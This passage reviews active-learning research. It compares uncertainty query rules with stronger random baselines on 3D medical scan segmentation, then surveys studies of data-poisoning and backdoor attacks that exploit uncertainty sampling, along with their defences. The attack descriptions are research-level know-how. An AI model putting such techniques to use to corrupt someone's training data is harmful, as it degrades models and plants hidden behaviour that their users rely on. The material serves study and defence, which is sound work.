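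These benchmarks provide little evidence about querying a deep network one example at a time. Munjal, Gashi, Ren and their colleagues all used batches. Lu and colleagues used single queries, but with support vector machines. Werner and colleagues included single queries for their smaller models, but used batches of at least 500 for the 18-layer ResNet.

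## Three-dimensional medical scans and a stronger random baseline

Munjal and colleagues found that better training can raise random sampling's accuracy enough to remove a query rule's lead. A better way of sampling at random can also remove it. In *nnActive*, Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2025) tested five uncertainty rules on three-dimensional medical scans. All five beat plain random sampling, but none reliably beat random sampling that favours the organs and tumours of interest.

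### Labelling part of a scan

The task is segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as kidney, tumour or background to every voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. A CT scan of the upper body can have more than 500 voxels along each side, or over 125 million in total. Specialists have to outline the structures in it.

The Dice score measures how well the predicted and true regions match. It is twice the volume they share, divided by the sum of their volumes. If a network marks 80 voxels as tumour, the true tumour has 120, and 70 voxels are in both, the score is 140/200, or 70%. Lüth and colleagues average the score over the classes, so a small gland counts as much as the liver.

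Labelling whole scans wastes effort because neighbouring regions look similar. In nnActive, annotators instead label small blocks called patches. A patch from an abdominal scan might measure 32 × 74 × 74 voxels. The network receives the surrounding tissue as context, but only the labelled voxels count towards its training loss. A query rule can therefore select one difficult region without a specialist having to outline everything else in the scan.

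### Better random baselines

Most of a scan is background, so a randomly placed patch often contains only air or tissue that nobody needs to outline. Small organs rarely appear; for example, if a gland is in 1% of patches, about two of 200 random patches will contain it.

A person can avoid this without a query rule. Finding an organ's rough location takes less time than outlining it, so Lüth and colleagues simulate someone who picks a structure at random and places a patch on it. Their "Random 66% FG" baseline (FG stands for foreground) places about two thirds of the patches this way, half centred on a randomly chosen class and half on the border of one. It places the remaining third completely at random. "Random 33% FG" reverses the proportions. The simulation uses the true labels to find the structures, so it never overlooks a small tumour, though a real person might.

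*Less Is More* (Burmeister, Fernandez Rosas and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by a different group, also suggested that simple baselines are hard to beat on scans. It queried two-dimensional slices of heart, hippocampus and prostate scans, and no rule beat random sampling by a large margin. Strided sampling, which skips neighbouring slices because they look similar, beat random sampling on all three datasets, but only with a suitable spacing, and the best spacing differed between datasets.

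### Uncertainty against both kinds of baseline

The nnActive study used four datasets, each with a small, a medium and a large label budget:

| Dataset | Structures to outline | Scans for training | Budgets (patches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 3 parts of the heart | 150 | 150, 300, 450 |
| AMOS | 15 abdominal organs | 150 | 200, 1,000, 2,500 |
| Hippocampus | 2 parts of the hippocampus | 195 | 100, 200, 300 |
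| KiTS | Kidneys, tumours, cysts | 225 | 200, 1,000, 2,500 |

The query rules were entropy, BALD and three versions of these with random noise added to the scores. Each rule scored a patch by averaging the uncertainty over its voxels. Lüth and colleagues used the first fifth of the annotation budget for a starting set that included every class, then used the rules to choose the rest in four equal batches. After each batch, they retrained five copies of nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation network that configures itself for each dataset. They repeated every experiment four times.

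Every uncertainty rule significantly beat plain random sampling in over 37% of comparisons, and the noisy rules never significantly lost to it. Against Random 66% FG, only entropy won more often than it lost, and only slightly. These are the final Dice scores at the medium budget:

| Dataset | Plain random | Random 66% FG | Entropy | Entropy with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 83.5 | 88.6 | 89.4 | 89.1 |
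| AMOS | 56.2 | 80.7 | 62.1 | 73.7 |
| Hippocampus | 89.1 | 89.0 | 89.2 | 89.1 |
| KiTS | 48.4 | 51.7 | 65.4 | 58.7 |

On AMOS, entropy scored about six points higher than plain random sampling but almost 19 points lower than the stronger baseline, Random 66% FG. A test against plain random sampling alone would have shown only the gain. Entropy kept querying similar patches and undersampled the adrenal glands, which the trained networks sometimes missed completely. Random 66% FG picks its classes at random, so it sampled these glands more often.

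The ranking reverses on KiTS. Networks trained on the foreground baselines often marked kidney or tumour where there was none, because their training patches covered too few kinds of background. The uncertainty rules queried those confusing background regions.

An equal number of patches does not mean equal work, since a patch of air takes almost no time to label. Lüth and colleagues therefore also measure how quickly a rule closes the gap to a network trained on all the labels, as annotators label more of the foreground:

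remaining gap = starting gap × e^(−γs),

where s is the additional share of the foreground labelled. A higher γ means more improvement for the same amount of outlining, and the gap halves when s reaches 0.69/γ. At the medium budget on KiTS, γ was 6.2 for entropy and 9.7 for its noisy version, so halving the gap took about 11% and 7% of the foreground. For Random 66% FG it took over half. But a rule can also get a high γ by labelling hardly any foreground. On ACDC, plain random sampling had the highest γ and the lowest Dice score.

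Lüth and colleagues concluded that they had too little evidence to recommend uncertainty rules in general, and that an improved random baseline may be enough in many practical cases. A random baseline also needs no retraining between rounds. Active learning with five rounds and five networks per round takes 25 training runs, whereas someone using random patches can collect all the labels first and train only five networks.

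### Smaller batches and longer training

Two further experiments suggest that entropy's failure on AMOS was partly due to the setup. With the large budget, entropy scored 72.0 with batches of 1,000 patches, 80.8 with 500 and 83.1 with 250. Random 66% FG stayed between 83.7 and 83.9 at all three batch sizes. This is strong evidence that large batches hurt entropy, either because the chosen patches overlap, because the model is retrained less often, or both.

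Training time mattered even more. With the medium budget, training for 500 passes through the data instead of 200 raised entropy's score from 62.1 to 83.4. To find out why, Lüth and colleagues trained new networks for 500 passes on the patches that the 200-pass networks had chosen. The new networks scored 81.6, so 19.5 of the 21.3 points gained came from training longer on the same patches, and only 1.8 came from choosing better ones. Random 66% FG still scored slightly higher, at 84.9, but with the large budget entropy overtook it by 87.5 to 87.0.

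### How ClaSP PE chooses patches

Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2026), in *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline*, used these findings to design a new rule. Its name, ClaSP PE, is short for Class-stratified Scheduled Power Predictive Entropy. Each round works as follows:

1. Run the current networks on every scan and calculate the entropy of the prediction at each voxel.
2. For each class other than background, multiply the entropy by the predicted probability of that class, and average the result over each patch.
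3. Add random noise to the logarithms of these scores and rank the patches separately for each class.
4. Fill 66% of the batch with equal numbers of patches from the tops of the class rankings.
5. Fill the rest from a ranking by ordinary entropy, also with noise.
6. Have annotators label the batch, retrain the networks, and use less noise in the next round.

The class rankings address the neglect of small organs on AMOS. Suppose the network gives every voxel in one patch probabilities of 0.49 for background, 0.50 for liver and 0.01 for adrenal gland, which has an entropy of 0.74. In another patch the probabilities are 0.85, 0 and 0.15, with an entropy of 0.42. Ordinary entropy ranks the first patch higher. The adrenal ranking multiplies each entropy by the adrenal probability, giving scores of 0.007 and 0.063, so the second patch ranks higher. This works only if the network already gives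 the glands some meaningful probability in roughly the right places.

The ordinary entropy ranking in step 5 keeps part of the batch for difficult regions, whatever their class.

The noise addresses overlap in the same way as the randomised scores described earlier, with a higher β favouring high-scoring patches more strongly. A fixed β is a poor compromise. When Lüth and colleagues varied the noise added to BALD on AMOS in the earlier study, the strongest noise they tried (β = 1) raised its score at the small budget from 34.1 to 56.2. At the large budget, β = 5 did better than β = 1, by 82.6 to 80.5. ClaSP PE therefore increases β over the run:

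β = 100^(t/T),

where t counts the query rounds from 0 to T. At the start β is 1, so a patch with twice the score of another is twice as likely to be drawn. Halfway through β is 10, and the same patch is about a thousand times as likely. By the last round β is 100, and the noise hardly matters.

### Results on the original benchmark

Lüth and colleagues tested ClaSP PE on the same four datasets and three budgets, with both the original patches and patches half as long on each side. Over these 24 settings, its final Dice score averaged 72.8, compared with 71.1 for Random 66% FG, 67.3 for entropy and 61.7 for plain random sampling. No other uncertainty rule had a higher average than the improved baselines.

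That lead of 1.7 points comes almost entirely from KiTS, where ClaSP PE beat Random 66% FG by an average of 13.6 points. It won by only 0.5 on ACDC and 0.1 on Hippocampus, and lost by 7.6 on AMOS, so "consistently" is too strong a word for its advantage over this baseline. The losses on AMOS were worst with few labels. A budget of 200 patches allows fewer than 14 for each of the 15 organs, compared with about 67 for each of the three KiTS classes. Longer training also reduced the losses on AMOS. With 500 passes and the original patch size, ClaSP PE scored 73.4 against 77.1 for Random 66% FG at the small budget, tied with it at the medium one, and scored 87.6 against 87.0 at the large one.

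The researchers also tested partial versions of the rule, using only the original patch size. The first column of scores averages their results over the 12 settings:

| Rule | All 12 settings | AMOS, small budget | KiTS, medium budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 74.7 | 39.2 | 65.4 |
| 33% of the batch from class rankings | 77.3 | 49.9 | 66.4 |
| 66% from class rankings | 78.7 | 53.4 | 68.4 |
| 66%, with constant noise | 78.2 | 59.6 | 63.9 |
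| 66%, with decreasing noise (ClaSP PE) | 79.1 | 59.8 | 67.0 |
| Random 66% FG | 76.9 | 71.1 | 51.7 |

Spreading the queries across classes accounts for most of the improvement and by itself moves entropy from below the improved baseline to above it. Constant noise helps with few labels on AMOS but lowers results on KiTS by 4.5 points, and decreasing the noise recovers most of that loss. Decreasing the noise adds only half a point on average and helps more by reducing annotation effort. At the medium budget on AMOS, it raised γ from 10.2 to 20.0, which halves the foreground annotators must label to close the same share of the gap.

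### Four datasets with the settings fixed beforehand

Lüth and colleagues chose the 66% share after comparing it with 33% on this benchmark, and based the range of noise on their earlier tests with three of the same datasets. Some of ClaSP PE's success could therefore come from fitting the rule to the benchmark. To check this, they ran ClaSP PE unchanged on four new datasets.

They wrote guidelines for the remaining choices. The patch size should match the median size of the structures, and each round should query 50 patches per class, or 100 for classes that vary a lot, such as tumours. They made one exception, leaving the liver out when they set the patch size for LiTS because it is so much larger than the tumours. These are the final Dice scores, averaged over four runs:

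| Dataset | Structures | Plain random | Random 66% FG | Entropy | ClaSP PE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiTS | Liver and its tumours | 52.4 | 50.1 | 65.4 | 65.8 |
| WORD | 16 abdominal structures | 78.0 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 78.4 |
| ToothFairy2 | 42 dental structures | 64.3 | 68.6 | 72.0 | 71.5 |
| MAMA-MIA | Breast tumours | 58.2 | 45.1 | 64.7 | 68.6 |

ClaSP PE was never significantly worse than either random baseline and beat them in over half of the comparisons. On MAMA-MIA, it used labels for only 0.09% of the voxels and came within 2.4 points of a network trained on all the labels.

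Ordinary entropy also finished ahead of both baselines on all four datasets, and slightly ahead of ClaSP PE on two. The guidelines set a larger budget for datasets with more classes, so this test avoids the shortage of labels that hurt both rules on AMOS. The results support using uncertainty when there are enough labels for every class, but only MAMA-MIA gives clear evidence that ClaSP PE's additions to entropy improve the final score.

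The "improved" baseline was also worse than plain random sampling on two of the datasets, by 13 points on MAMA-MIA. As on KiTS, the reason may be too little background in the training patches. Testing ClaSP PE only against Random 66% FG would have greatly overstated its advantage on those scans, so a fair comparison needs both baselines.

### One research group and one kind of data

The same group designed the improved baselines, the benchmark and ClaSP PE, and ran all the experiments with nnU-Net. Burmeister and colleagues independently found that simple baselines are strong on medical scans, but they worked with slices and did not test ClaSP PE. The average Dice score also favours a rule that divides its queries equally among the classes. If only the tumour matters to a doctor, labelling patches chosen for the other classes may be wasted effort.

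Neither nnActive nor the later study tested core-set selection. A typical KiTS scan has about 188,000 possible patches but only about 500 slices, so comparing patches with one another takes a lot of computation. Lüth and colleagues add that there is no settled way to represent a patch as a list of features when its size differs from that of the network's input. Their results therefore compare uncertainty rules with random baselines, and do not show how a distance-based batch method would perform on the same scans.

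## Poisoned examples placed where the model is unsure

The experiments so far used pools that nobody had tampered with. An attacker who can work out where the model is unsure can predict which examples uncertainty sampling will pick for people to label next.

In *Sampling Attack against Active Learning in Adversarial Environment* (2012), Zhao, Long and colleagues tried this on a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model often used to filter spam. They attacked the pool by adding and deleting examples, and both methods made active learning less efficient. In two later experiments, attackers lowered a model's accuracy even though the annotator labelled every example honestly.

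### Correct labels that mislead a support vector machine

Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2014), in *Adversarial Active Learning*, had attacked a support vector machine on a problem with only two features. In each round their attacker added a point near the decision boundary, where uncertainty sampling would pick it. Miller and colleagues criticised this work in their 2017 study. (David Miller led the 2017 study and Brad Miller the 2014 paper.)

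They objected mainly to how much the attacker knew. The 2014 attacker knew the true distribution of features and classes, which is enough to write down the best possible classifier without training one. The attacker also knew the exact classifier after every new label. An outside attacker might have to probe the system many times between labels to learn this, and the number of probes grows with the number of features.

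They also argued that the attack depended on the annotator giving wrong labels to the attacker's points, an assumption the 2014 paper did not state clearly. Such mislabelling seemed unrealistic to them if it had to happen often. In their 2019 review, however, Miller and colleagues accepted that the assumption is reasonable if the annotator is unreliable or is an insider working for the attacker.

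Their own experiment used an honest annotator. The attacker no longer knew the true distribution, but still knew the labelled examples, the pool and the current boundary. That is a lot for an outsider to know, and they had said that the classifier is hard to observe round by round. In every round, the attacker added one example on the current boundary, chosen to help the learner as little as possible.

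A correct label can do harm because a support vector machine places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest labelled examples. Suppose two classes form round clouds centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best boundary is the vertical axis, which misclassifies 2.3% of points. A support vector machine trained on one labelled point at each centre finds this boundary. An attacker then adds a point at height 3, barely to the right of the axis, and the annotator correctly assigns it to the right-hand class. The boundary with the widest gap now tilts by about 34 degrees, and the error rises to 4.8%.

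Miller and colleagues used the same two clouds. The learner started with five labelled examples from each class and a pool of 190 others. It queried one example at a time and retrained after every label. Under strict uncertainty sampling, it picked the attacker's example every time, and after nine queries the boundary had visibly tilted.

Averaged over ten runs, the attack worked for only about the first 15 queries, after which the learner recovered and found a good boundary. Two well-separated points are enough to fix a straight line, so the learner can eventually find the true boundary even from an attacker's points, if their labels are correct. *Exploring Adversarial Examples for Efficient Active Learning in Machine Learning Classifiers* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) proposes making artificial examples near the boundary to speed up learning.

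The attack delayed learning much more on images than it had on two-dimensional data. Miller and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier to tell handwritten 5s from 6s in MNIST, again starting with five labels per class and a pool of 190. With 784 pixel values, a few dozen labels leave the direction of the boundary largely undetermined, so correctly labelled points take far longer to fix it. Țifrea and colleagues' analysis of logistic regression gives a similar reason why labels near the boundary can mislead when features outnumber labels.

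Some of the attacker's images looked like a 5 and a 6 printed on top of each other. The experiment's annotator was a classifier trained on all the digits, and it had to choose one digit or the other. A person might have refused, since human annotators can reject examples they cannot classify with confidence, as Miller and colleagues point out when criticising other attacks. An option to answer "neither" would probably have weakened their own attack too.

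### Mixing uncertainty with another rule

Their defence is to have the learner use a different query rule with probability p and uncertainty sampling otherwise. In their tests, the other rule was maximum expected utility, which estimates how well the model would classify the data after learning each candidate's label and picks the candidate with the best estimate. The attacker's examples score badly on this measure by design.

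Mixing uncertainty sampling with another rule limits how many poisoned examples the learner labels. Over 20 queries, strict uncertainty sampling selects all 20 of the attacker's examples. With p = 0.75, the other rule makes about 15 of the 20 choices, so the learner labels only about five poisoned examples if that rule avoids them. Random sampling would select about one, because the attacker's examples make up only a small part of the pool.

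Miller and colleagues plotted the test errors as curves. On the digits, the rules compared like this:

| Query rule | With the attack | Without the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | Worst | Best |
| Maximum expected utility | Fastest gains at first, then settles on a poor boundary | Same pattern |
| Mixed | Better as p rises from 0.25 to 0.75, with a fast and steady fall in error at 0.75 | Little difference between values of p |
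| Random sampling | Does well | Does poorly |

In the two-dimensional problem, random sampling also withstood the attack but ended up less accurate than the mixed rules. Maximum expected utility also produced a poor boundary there because it selected many of its examples from one class. Mixing in some uncertainty sampling corrects that imbalance.

Without an attack, mixing does little harm. Uncertainty sampling was the best rule on the clean digits, so any mixture performs somewhat worse, but Miller and colleagues judged the loss in accuracy and learning speed to be insignificant. Ten runs on two small problems are not enough to rule out a modest loss.

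Scoring candidates by expected utility also takes computing time, because the learner has to work out how the model would change under each label a candidate might have. With 190 candidates and two classes, that means 380 small training runs before every query. This is easy for a linear classifier but infeasible for a large network, where random sampling would be the practical choice.

The attacker in these tests targeted uncertainty sampling even when the learner mixed its selection rules. In their later review, Miller and colleagues note that attackers who know about a defence have often beaten it by targeting it. An attacker who knew about the mixture could look for examples that score well on both rules. Random selection is harder to exploit because an example's properties don't affect its chance of being drawn.

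The review also suggests mixing in other rules, including one that picks the example least like the rest. That rule helps find classes nobody knew about, but it gives an attacker another predictable target.

### Images that a frozen network cannot tell apart

Support vector machines are unusually sensitive to single examples. The review describes an attack on MNIST in which adding one mislabelled example raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. According to the review, deep networks are probably less fragile, so an attacker would need to poison a larger share of the training data. Uncertainty sampling can produce that larger share by filling the labelled set with poisoned examples.

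Müller and Böttinger (2021) showed this in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, using a common setup for deep networks when labels are scarce. A large pretrained network, whose weights stay fixed, turns each image into a list of features. The learner trains only a small classifier, with one or two layers, on those features and chooses its queries by entropy.

The attacker in this study knew which pretrained network the learner used, but not the small classifier or the query rule, and could not change any labels. This assumption about the attacker's knowledge is more plausible than the one in the support vector machine experiments. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about related attacks, noting that most people who reuse a pretrained network start from "standard public reference models".

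Small changes to an image can greatly alter its features while being almost invisible to a person. The poisoned images still looked like ordinary birds, horses and dogs, and the annotator labelled them correctly. But the frozen network gave them all nearly the same features. The small classifier takes only those features as input, so it could not distinguish a poisoned bird from a poisoned dog.

Poisoned examples that share a point but have different labels keep the classifier unsure however many labels it gets. If the poison contains equal numbers of all ten classes, the best prediction at that point is 10% for each class, which has an entropy of 2.30 nats, the highest possible with ten classes. With ordinary near-copies, labeling one usually makes the model confident about the rest, but here the next label is likely to differ from the last. Active learning also kept selecting questions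 that Karamcheti and colleagues' models could not learn, though nobody had planted those questions.

The shared features also differed from those of ordinary images, so the classifier was unsure about the poisoned examples before anyone had labelled them.

### Five hundred queries, all poisoned

Müller and Böttinger tested CIFAR-10, STL10 (another set of photographs with ten classes) and recordings of ten spoken commands. Each learner started with 20 clean labels and made 500 queries from a pool to which the attacker had added 500 poisoned examples. The last column gives the concentration factor, the share of the poison labelled divided by the share expected at random:

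| Data | Layers in classifier | Accuracy, clean pool | Accuracy, poisoned pool | Poison labelled | Expected at random | Approximate factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 1 | 86.2% | 34.7% | 100% | 12.6% | 8 |
| STL10 | 2 | 84.4% | 70.0% | 86.0% | 12.6% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 43.2% | 26.7% | 100% | 1.3% | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 42.8% | 34.1% | 83.2% | 1.3% | 64 |
| Spoken commands | 1 | 25.2% | 14.3% | 100% | 1.6% | 63 |
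| Spoken commands | 2 | 26.3% | 14.1% | 99.8% | 1.6% | 62 |

With a one-layer classifier on STL10, all 500 examples that entropy sampling selected were poisoned. Random sampling would have selected about 63 poisoned examples (12.6%), so entropy sampling selected about 8 times as many. This ratio is much higher on the other datasets only because their pools are larger. With one-layer classifiers, entropy sampling selected all the poisoned examples in every dataset, so the ratio could not have been higher on any of them.

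STL10 gives the clearest evidence of damage because the other classifiers were weak even without poison. The one for spoken commands, for example, was right only a quarter of the time.

Contradictory labels at the same point may have distorted the classifier, and accuracy also fell because poisoned examples used up queries that could have labeled ordinary images. The one-layer classifier wasted all 500 queries this way, so it had to learn about ordinary images from its 20 starting labels. Müller and Böttinger do not report the accuracy of a model trained on those 20 labels alone, which would show how much of the damage came from wasted queries.

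The two-layer result suggests that wasting queries on poisoned images matters a lot. On STL10, the two-layer learner labelled 430 poisoned images, which left 70 queries for clean ones. It still reached 70.0% accuracy, twice that of the one-layer classifier, despite hundreds of contradictory labels in its training set. The extra layer may also have helped in other ways, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

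### Retraining the feature extractor

Müller and Böttinger completely removed the effect of the attack by unfreezing the pretrained network and training it together with the classifier. The poisoned images share their features only under the original weights. Once those weights can change, the network learns from the correct labels to separate a poisoned bird from a poisoned dog, and the poisoned images become usable training data.

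Work outside active learning suggests the same. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) trained networks on deliberately poisoned data to increase their resistance to poisoning, and this made it much harder for attackers to give different images matching features.

Retraining needs many labels, but active learning starts with few. The image network in Müller and Böttinger's tests has more than 25 million weights, or about 48,000 for each of the 520 labels available by the end. Training all the weights on so little data risks overfitting and takes far more computation than training the small classifier. The learner could wait for more labels, but the attacker can keep filling the labelled set in the meantime. Those early labels are correct, though, so they may regain some value once retraining becomes possible.

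Another option is to look for the poison in the features. A program would easily detect hundreds of examples with almost identical features and conflicting labels, even if each picture looks normal to a person. Müller and Böttinger did not test this. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) tested a related filter on a different attack, again with a frozen network but without active learning. Poison reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.0% to 71.5% in one setting and to 59.6% in another. Removing anomalous examples raised accuracy to about 86% in both.

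### How batch methods might respond

Neither experiment included a batch method designed to avoid overlap, so its response is a matter of inference from the way it chooses examples.

Core-set selection would probably label very few of the colliding images. Their shared point lies away from ordinary images, so the k-center rule, which selects examples far from those already labelled, might well pick one poisoned image early. The others would then be very close to a labelled example, and the rule would be unlikely to query them. If it labelled one of the 500 on STL10, the poison selection rate would be 0.2% and the concentration factor about 0.02, compared with 8 for entropy sampling.

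This depends on the rule measuring distance with the same frozen features the attacker targeted. If it compared pixels instead, the poisoned images would look about as varied as any others, and the rule might select roughly as many of them for labeling as random sampling would.

Batch methods that start from uncertainty could do much worse. Cluster-Margin first keeps the examples with the smallest margins, then spreads its choices across clusters. The top two classes are nearly tied at the shared point, so poisoned images would easily pass the margin filter. If the filter has 200 places and there are 500 poisoned images, they could fill every place and leave the clustering step with only poisoned images to choose from.

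BADGE's behaviour is harder to predict. Colliding images with the same predicted class have almost identical gradient embeddings, so BADGE would rarely draw two of them in one batch. But it relies on retraining to steer later batches away from images like those already labelled, and retraining cannot do that here, so BADGE could return to the same point in every batch. Its embeddings also shrink when an image's feature values are small, so its choices depend heavily on where the shared point lies.

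An attacker who expected core-set selection would spread out the poisoned images. Suppose no ordinary image in a pool is more than 10 units from its nearest labeled image, while each of 500 poisoned images is at least 20 units from every other image. Greedy k-center selection would then label all 500 before any ordinary image. On a pool the size of STL10's, that gives the same factor of about 8 that the colliding images achieved against entropy sampling. Sener and Savarese's allowance for outliers is too small to let the method ignore even one image in a pool of 4,000.

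It is less clear whether such poison would damage the model as much. Isolated images with correct labels do not contradict one another, so they might mainly waste queries. The attack would also be harder if the learner retrained its network in every round, as Sener and Savarese did, because the distances would keep changing.

Some measurements support the worry about isolated examples, although none comes from an attack on core-set selection in active learning. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) tested greedy k-center selection on CIFAR-10 after adding noise, blur and similar corruption to 7.5% of the images. The rule picked many of the corrupted images. Training on 1,500 images chosen this way gave 42.4% accuracy with or without the corruption, because the rule was already choosing unrepresentative images from the clean data. Random selection gave about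 51%.

In the same paper's active learning tests, corruption did hurt the uncertainty rules. With 2,900 labels, entropy sampling fell from 53.7% to 50.1%, while random sampling stayed at about 53.5%. The images were corrupted at random, so a deliberate attacker could presumably do more harm.

The closest test with real poison is by Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*. They chose subsets of a CIFAR-10 training set in which 5% of the images carried a backdoor. Greedy k-center selection failed to exclude the poisoned images. Uncertainty rules did better, giving subsets with less than 5% poison, the opposite of what Müller and Böttinger found.

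The two results are compatible because Zhao and Wressnegger's model had already trained on the poisoned images and their labels. It learned the backdoor pattern quickly, so it was confident about those images. In active learning, the model has not yet trained on the labels, and Müller and Böttinger's attacker made sure that training on them would not help. A rule that avoids poisoned examples when cleaning a labelled dataset may therefore favour them when choosing what to label.

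A filter for outliers might protect core-set selection from spread-out poison. Miller and colleagues describe attacks that get past such filters by packing the poison closely together, but k-center selection would mostly ignore poison packed that way. An attacker facing both defences might try something in between, such as 50 tight groups of ten images each. If the groups were dense enough to pass the filter and far enough apart to be selected, core-set selection would label about one image from each, or 50 of the 500 poisoned images. On STL10, that 10% is slightly below the 12.6% expected from random sampling.

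## Backdoors that enter through the query rule

Müller and Böttinger's poison cut the model's accuracy, so anyone who tested the model on clean images would have noticed a problem. A backdoor is harder to notice because it leaves that accuracy almost unchanged. If annotators label honestly, the attacker has to put the backdoor pattern on images that belong to the class the attacker wants the model to predict, and the query rule has to select enough of them.

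Zhi and colleagues measured how much uncertainty sampling helps such an attacker. They adapted a network trained on ordinary images to a pool of blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded ones, all of which it misclassified at first. In each of ten rounds, the query rule selected 1% of the pool, and the network continued training from its previous weights. The attacker could alter 0.5% or 1% of the pool and see the network's design and weights, but could not change any labels. This access let the attacker tune the poisoned images to produce high-entropy predictions. The researchers ran each experiment three times and averaged the results over ten choices of the attacker's class.

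### How much poison each rule selected

The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 with 0.5% of the pool poisoned. Backdoor success is the share of pattern-carrying test images that the finished model put in the attacker's class. The concentration factor is the share of the poison selected, divided by the 10% that random sampling would select on average.

| Query rule | Poison selected | Concentration factor | Backdoor success | Accuracy on clean images |
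|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6% | 0.9 | 16.4% | 57.8% |
| Margin | 35.5% | 3.6 | 30.0% | 57.2% |
| Entropy | 89.4% | 8.9 | 43.7% | 55.2% |
| Least confidence | 95.8% | 9.6 | 48.2% | 56.6% |

In the earlier example of 1,000 labels from a pool of 10,000 images, 50 of them poisoned, entropy sampling would select about 45 poisoned images at this rate, compared with about five for random sampling. Poisoned images would make up about 4.5% of the newly labeled images, compared with 0.5% of the pool.

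With ten classes, a model without a backdoor would put roughly 10% of the test images in the attacker's class, because about that many belong there. The 16.4% under random sampling therefore indicates a weak backdoor. The 43.7% under entropy sampling indicates a much stronger one, though it still fails more than half the time.

To estimate how much damage the poison could do, Zhi and colleagues put every poisoned image in the first batch, and the backdoor succeeded 46.0% of the time. Entropy sampling came close to that rate and least confidence slightly exceeded it, so differences of two or three points are probably noise. Across query rules and rounds, the poison selection rate and the backdoor success rate had a correlation of about 0.7. That calculation counts rounds of the same run as separate observations, so it makes the relationship look more certain than it is.

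The attacker tuned the images for entropy, which may be why margin sampling looks much safer than the other two uncertainty rules. An image can have high entropy even when its top class is clearly more probable than any other, as in the earlier 41-class example. An attacker who expected margin sampling might get more poisoned images selected.

Entropy sampling also selected more poison than random sampling when the attacker did no tuning but still started from images the network was unsure about. It selected 29.1% of the poison, compared with 7.6% for random sampling, and backdoor success was 29.7%, compared with 14.6%. In one test on Fashion-MNIST, however, entropy sampling selected only 2.0% of the untuned poison and random sampling selected 12.8%, presumably because the pattern made the network more confident. Tuning raised entropy sampling's share to 62.2%.

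### Most of the poison arrives in the first batch

On CIFAR-10, entropy sampling had selected 89.4% of the tuned poison after one round, and the share was still 89.4% after ten. With a pool of 10,000 images, the first batch contains 100, so about 45 of them would be poisoned. When the attacker poisoned 1% of the pool, about 73 of the 100 were poisoned.

After the first round, entropy sampling no longer favoured the poisoned images. This is clearest for the untuned ones, because more of them were left. Entropy sampling selected 23.8% of them in the first round and had selected 29.1% by the end, so the nine later rounds selected about 7% of those remaining, whereas random sampling would have selected about 9%.

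Zhi and colleagues suggest that the first round of training shifts the decision boundaries, so the network is no longer uncertain about the same images. The network may also learn the pattern quickly and become confident about any image that contains it, as Zhao and Wressnegger's network did.

This concentration may also make the attack easier to notice. All the poisoned images belong to the attacker's class, so a first batch of 100 would contain at least 45 images from one class, compared with about ten in a balanced batch. Someone could check for this imbalance without knowing the pattern. The imbalance would not prove an attack, because a clean batch can also be unbalanced when one class is especially difficult for the network to classify. Label checking, which the next section covers, would not catch these images because their labels are correct.

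Zhi and colleagues suggest two defences that they did not test. One is to look for anomalies among the selected images. The other is to vary the query rule at random or combine several rules, much like the mixture that Miller and colleagues tested. Changing the rule would matter most in the first batch, since a random first batch of 100 would contain only about one poisoned image when 1% of the pool is poisoned.

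### Why clean accuracy does not reveal the attack

Clean test images don't contain the attacker's pattern, so they don't activate the backdoor. The poisoned images also have correct labels, so the model can still learn something useful about their class from them. On CIFAR-10, the model trained with entropy sampling on the poisoned pool scored 55.2% on clean images, while the comparison model, whose pool had no poison, scored 55.0%. Both scores are low because the pool contained only images that the original network had misclassified. Accuracy on ordinary images from the original source also remained stable.

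A few patterned images in the test set would hardly change the measured accuracy. If 10 of 10,000 test images carried the pattern and the model misclassified all of them, accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, much less than the differences between query rules in the table. To measure the backdoor, a tester has to score patterned images separately, which requires knowing or guessing the pattern.

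On CIFAR-10, entropy sampling offered no gain in clean accuracy to offset the extra backdoor risk, since random sampling had both the highest clean accuracy and the lowest backdoor success. On Fashion-MNIST, there was a trade-off. With the same pattern and 0.5% of the pool poisoned, entropy sampling had higher clean accuracy than random sampling (52.5% versus 50.1%) but also higher backdoor success (29.0% versus 18.1%).

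### Different patterns and datasets

Zhi and colleagues tested two existing backdoor patterns, SIG and CL. The CIFAR-10 table above uses SIG. The next table covers both, with 1% of the pool poisoned. Its last column gives backdoor success when the researchers forced all the poison into the first batch.

| Pattern and dataset | Poison selected, random | Poison selected, entropy | Success, random | Success, entropy | Success, all poison |
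|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG, CIFAR-10 | 9.4% | 73.6% | 19.9% | 48.1% | 60.3% |
| SIG, Fashion-MNIST | 10.1% | 79.7% | 21.6% | 34.2% | 31.5% |
| SIG, SVHN | 11.0% | 86.2% | 84.4% | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| CL, CIFAR-10 | 8.8% | 74.0% | 11.5% | 33.8% | 66.6% |
| CL, Fashion-MNIST | 8.4% | 61.8% | 13.3% | 22.4% | 47.6% |
| CL, SVHN | 11.1% | 67.3% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 10.1% |

Entropy sampling selected six to eight times as much poison as random sampling in every row, but the effect on the backdoor varied widely. On SVHN, the CL pattern had no effect even when the network trained on all the poison, while the SIG pattern reached a success rate of 84.4% under random sampling, with only about a tenth of the poison. Random sampling therefore reduces exposure to poison, but the small amount it selects can still be enough to create a backdoor.

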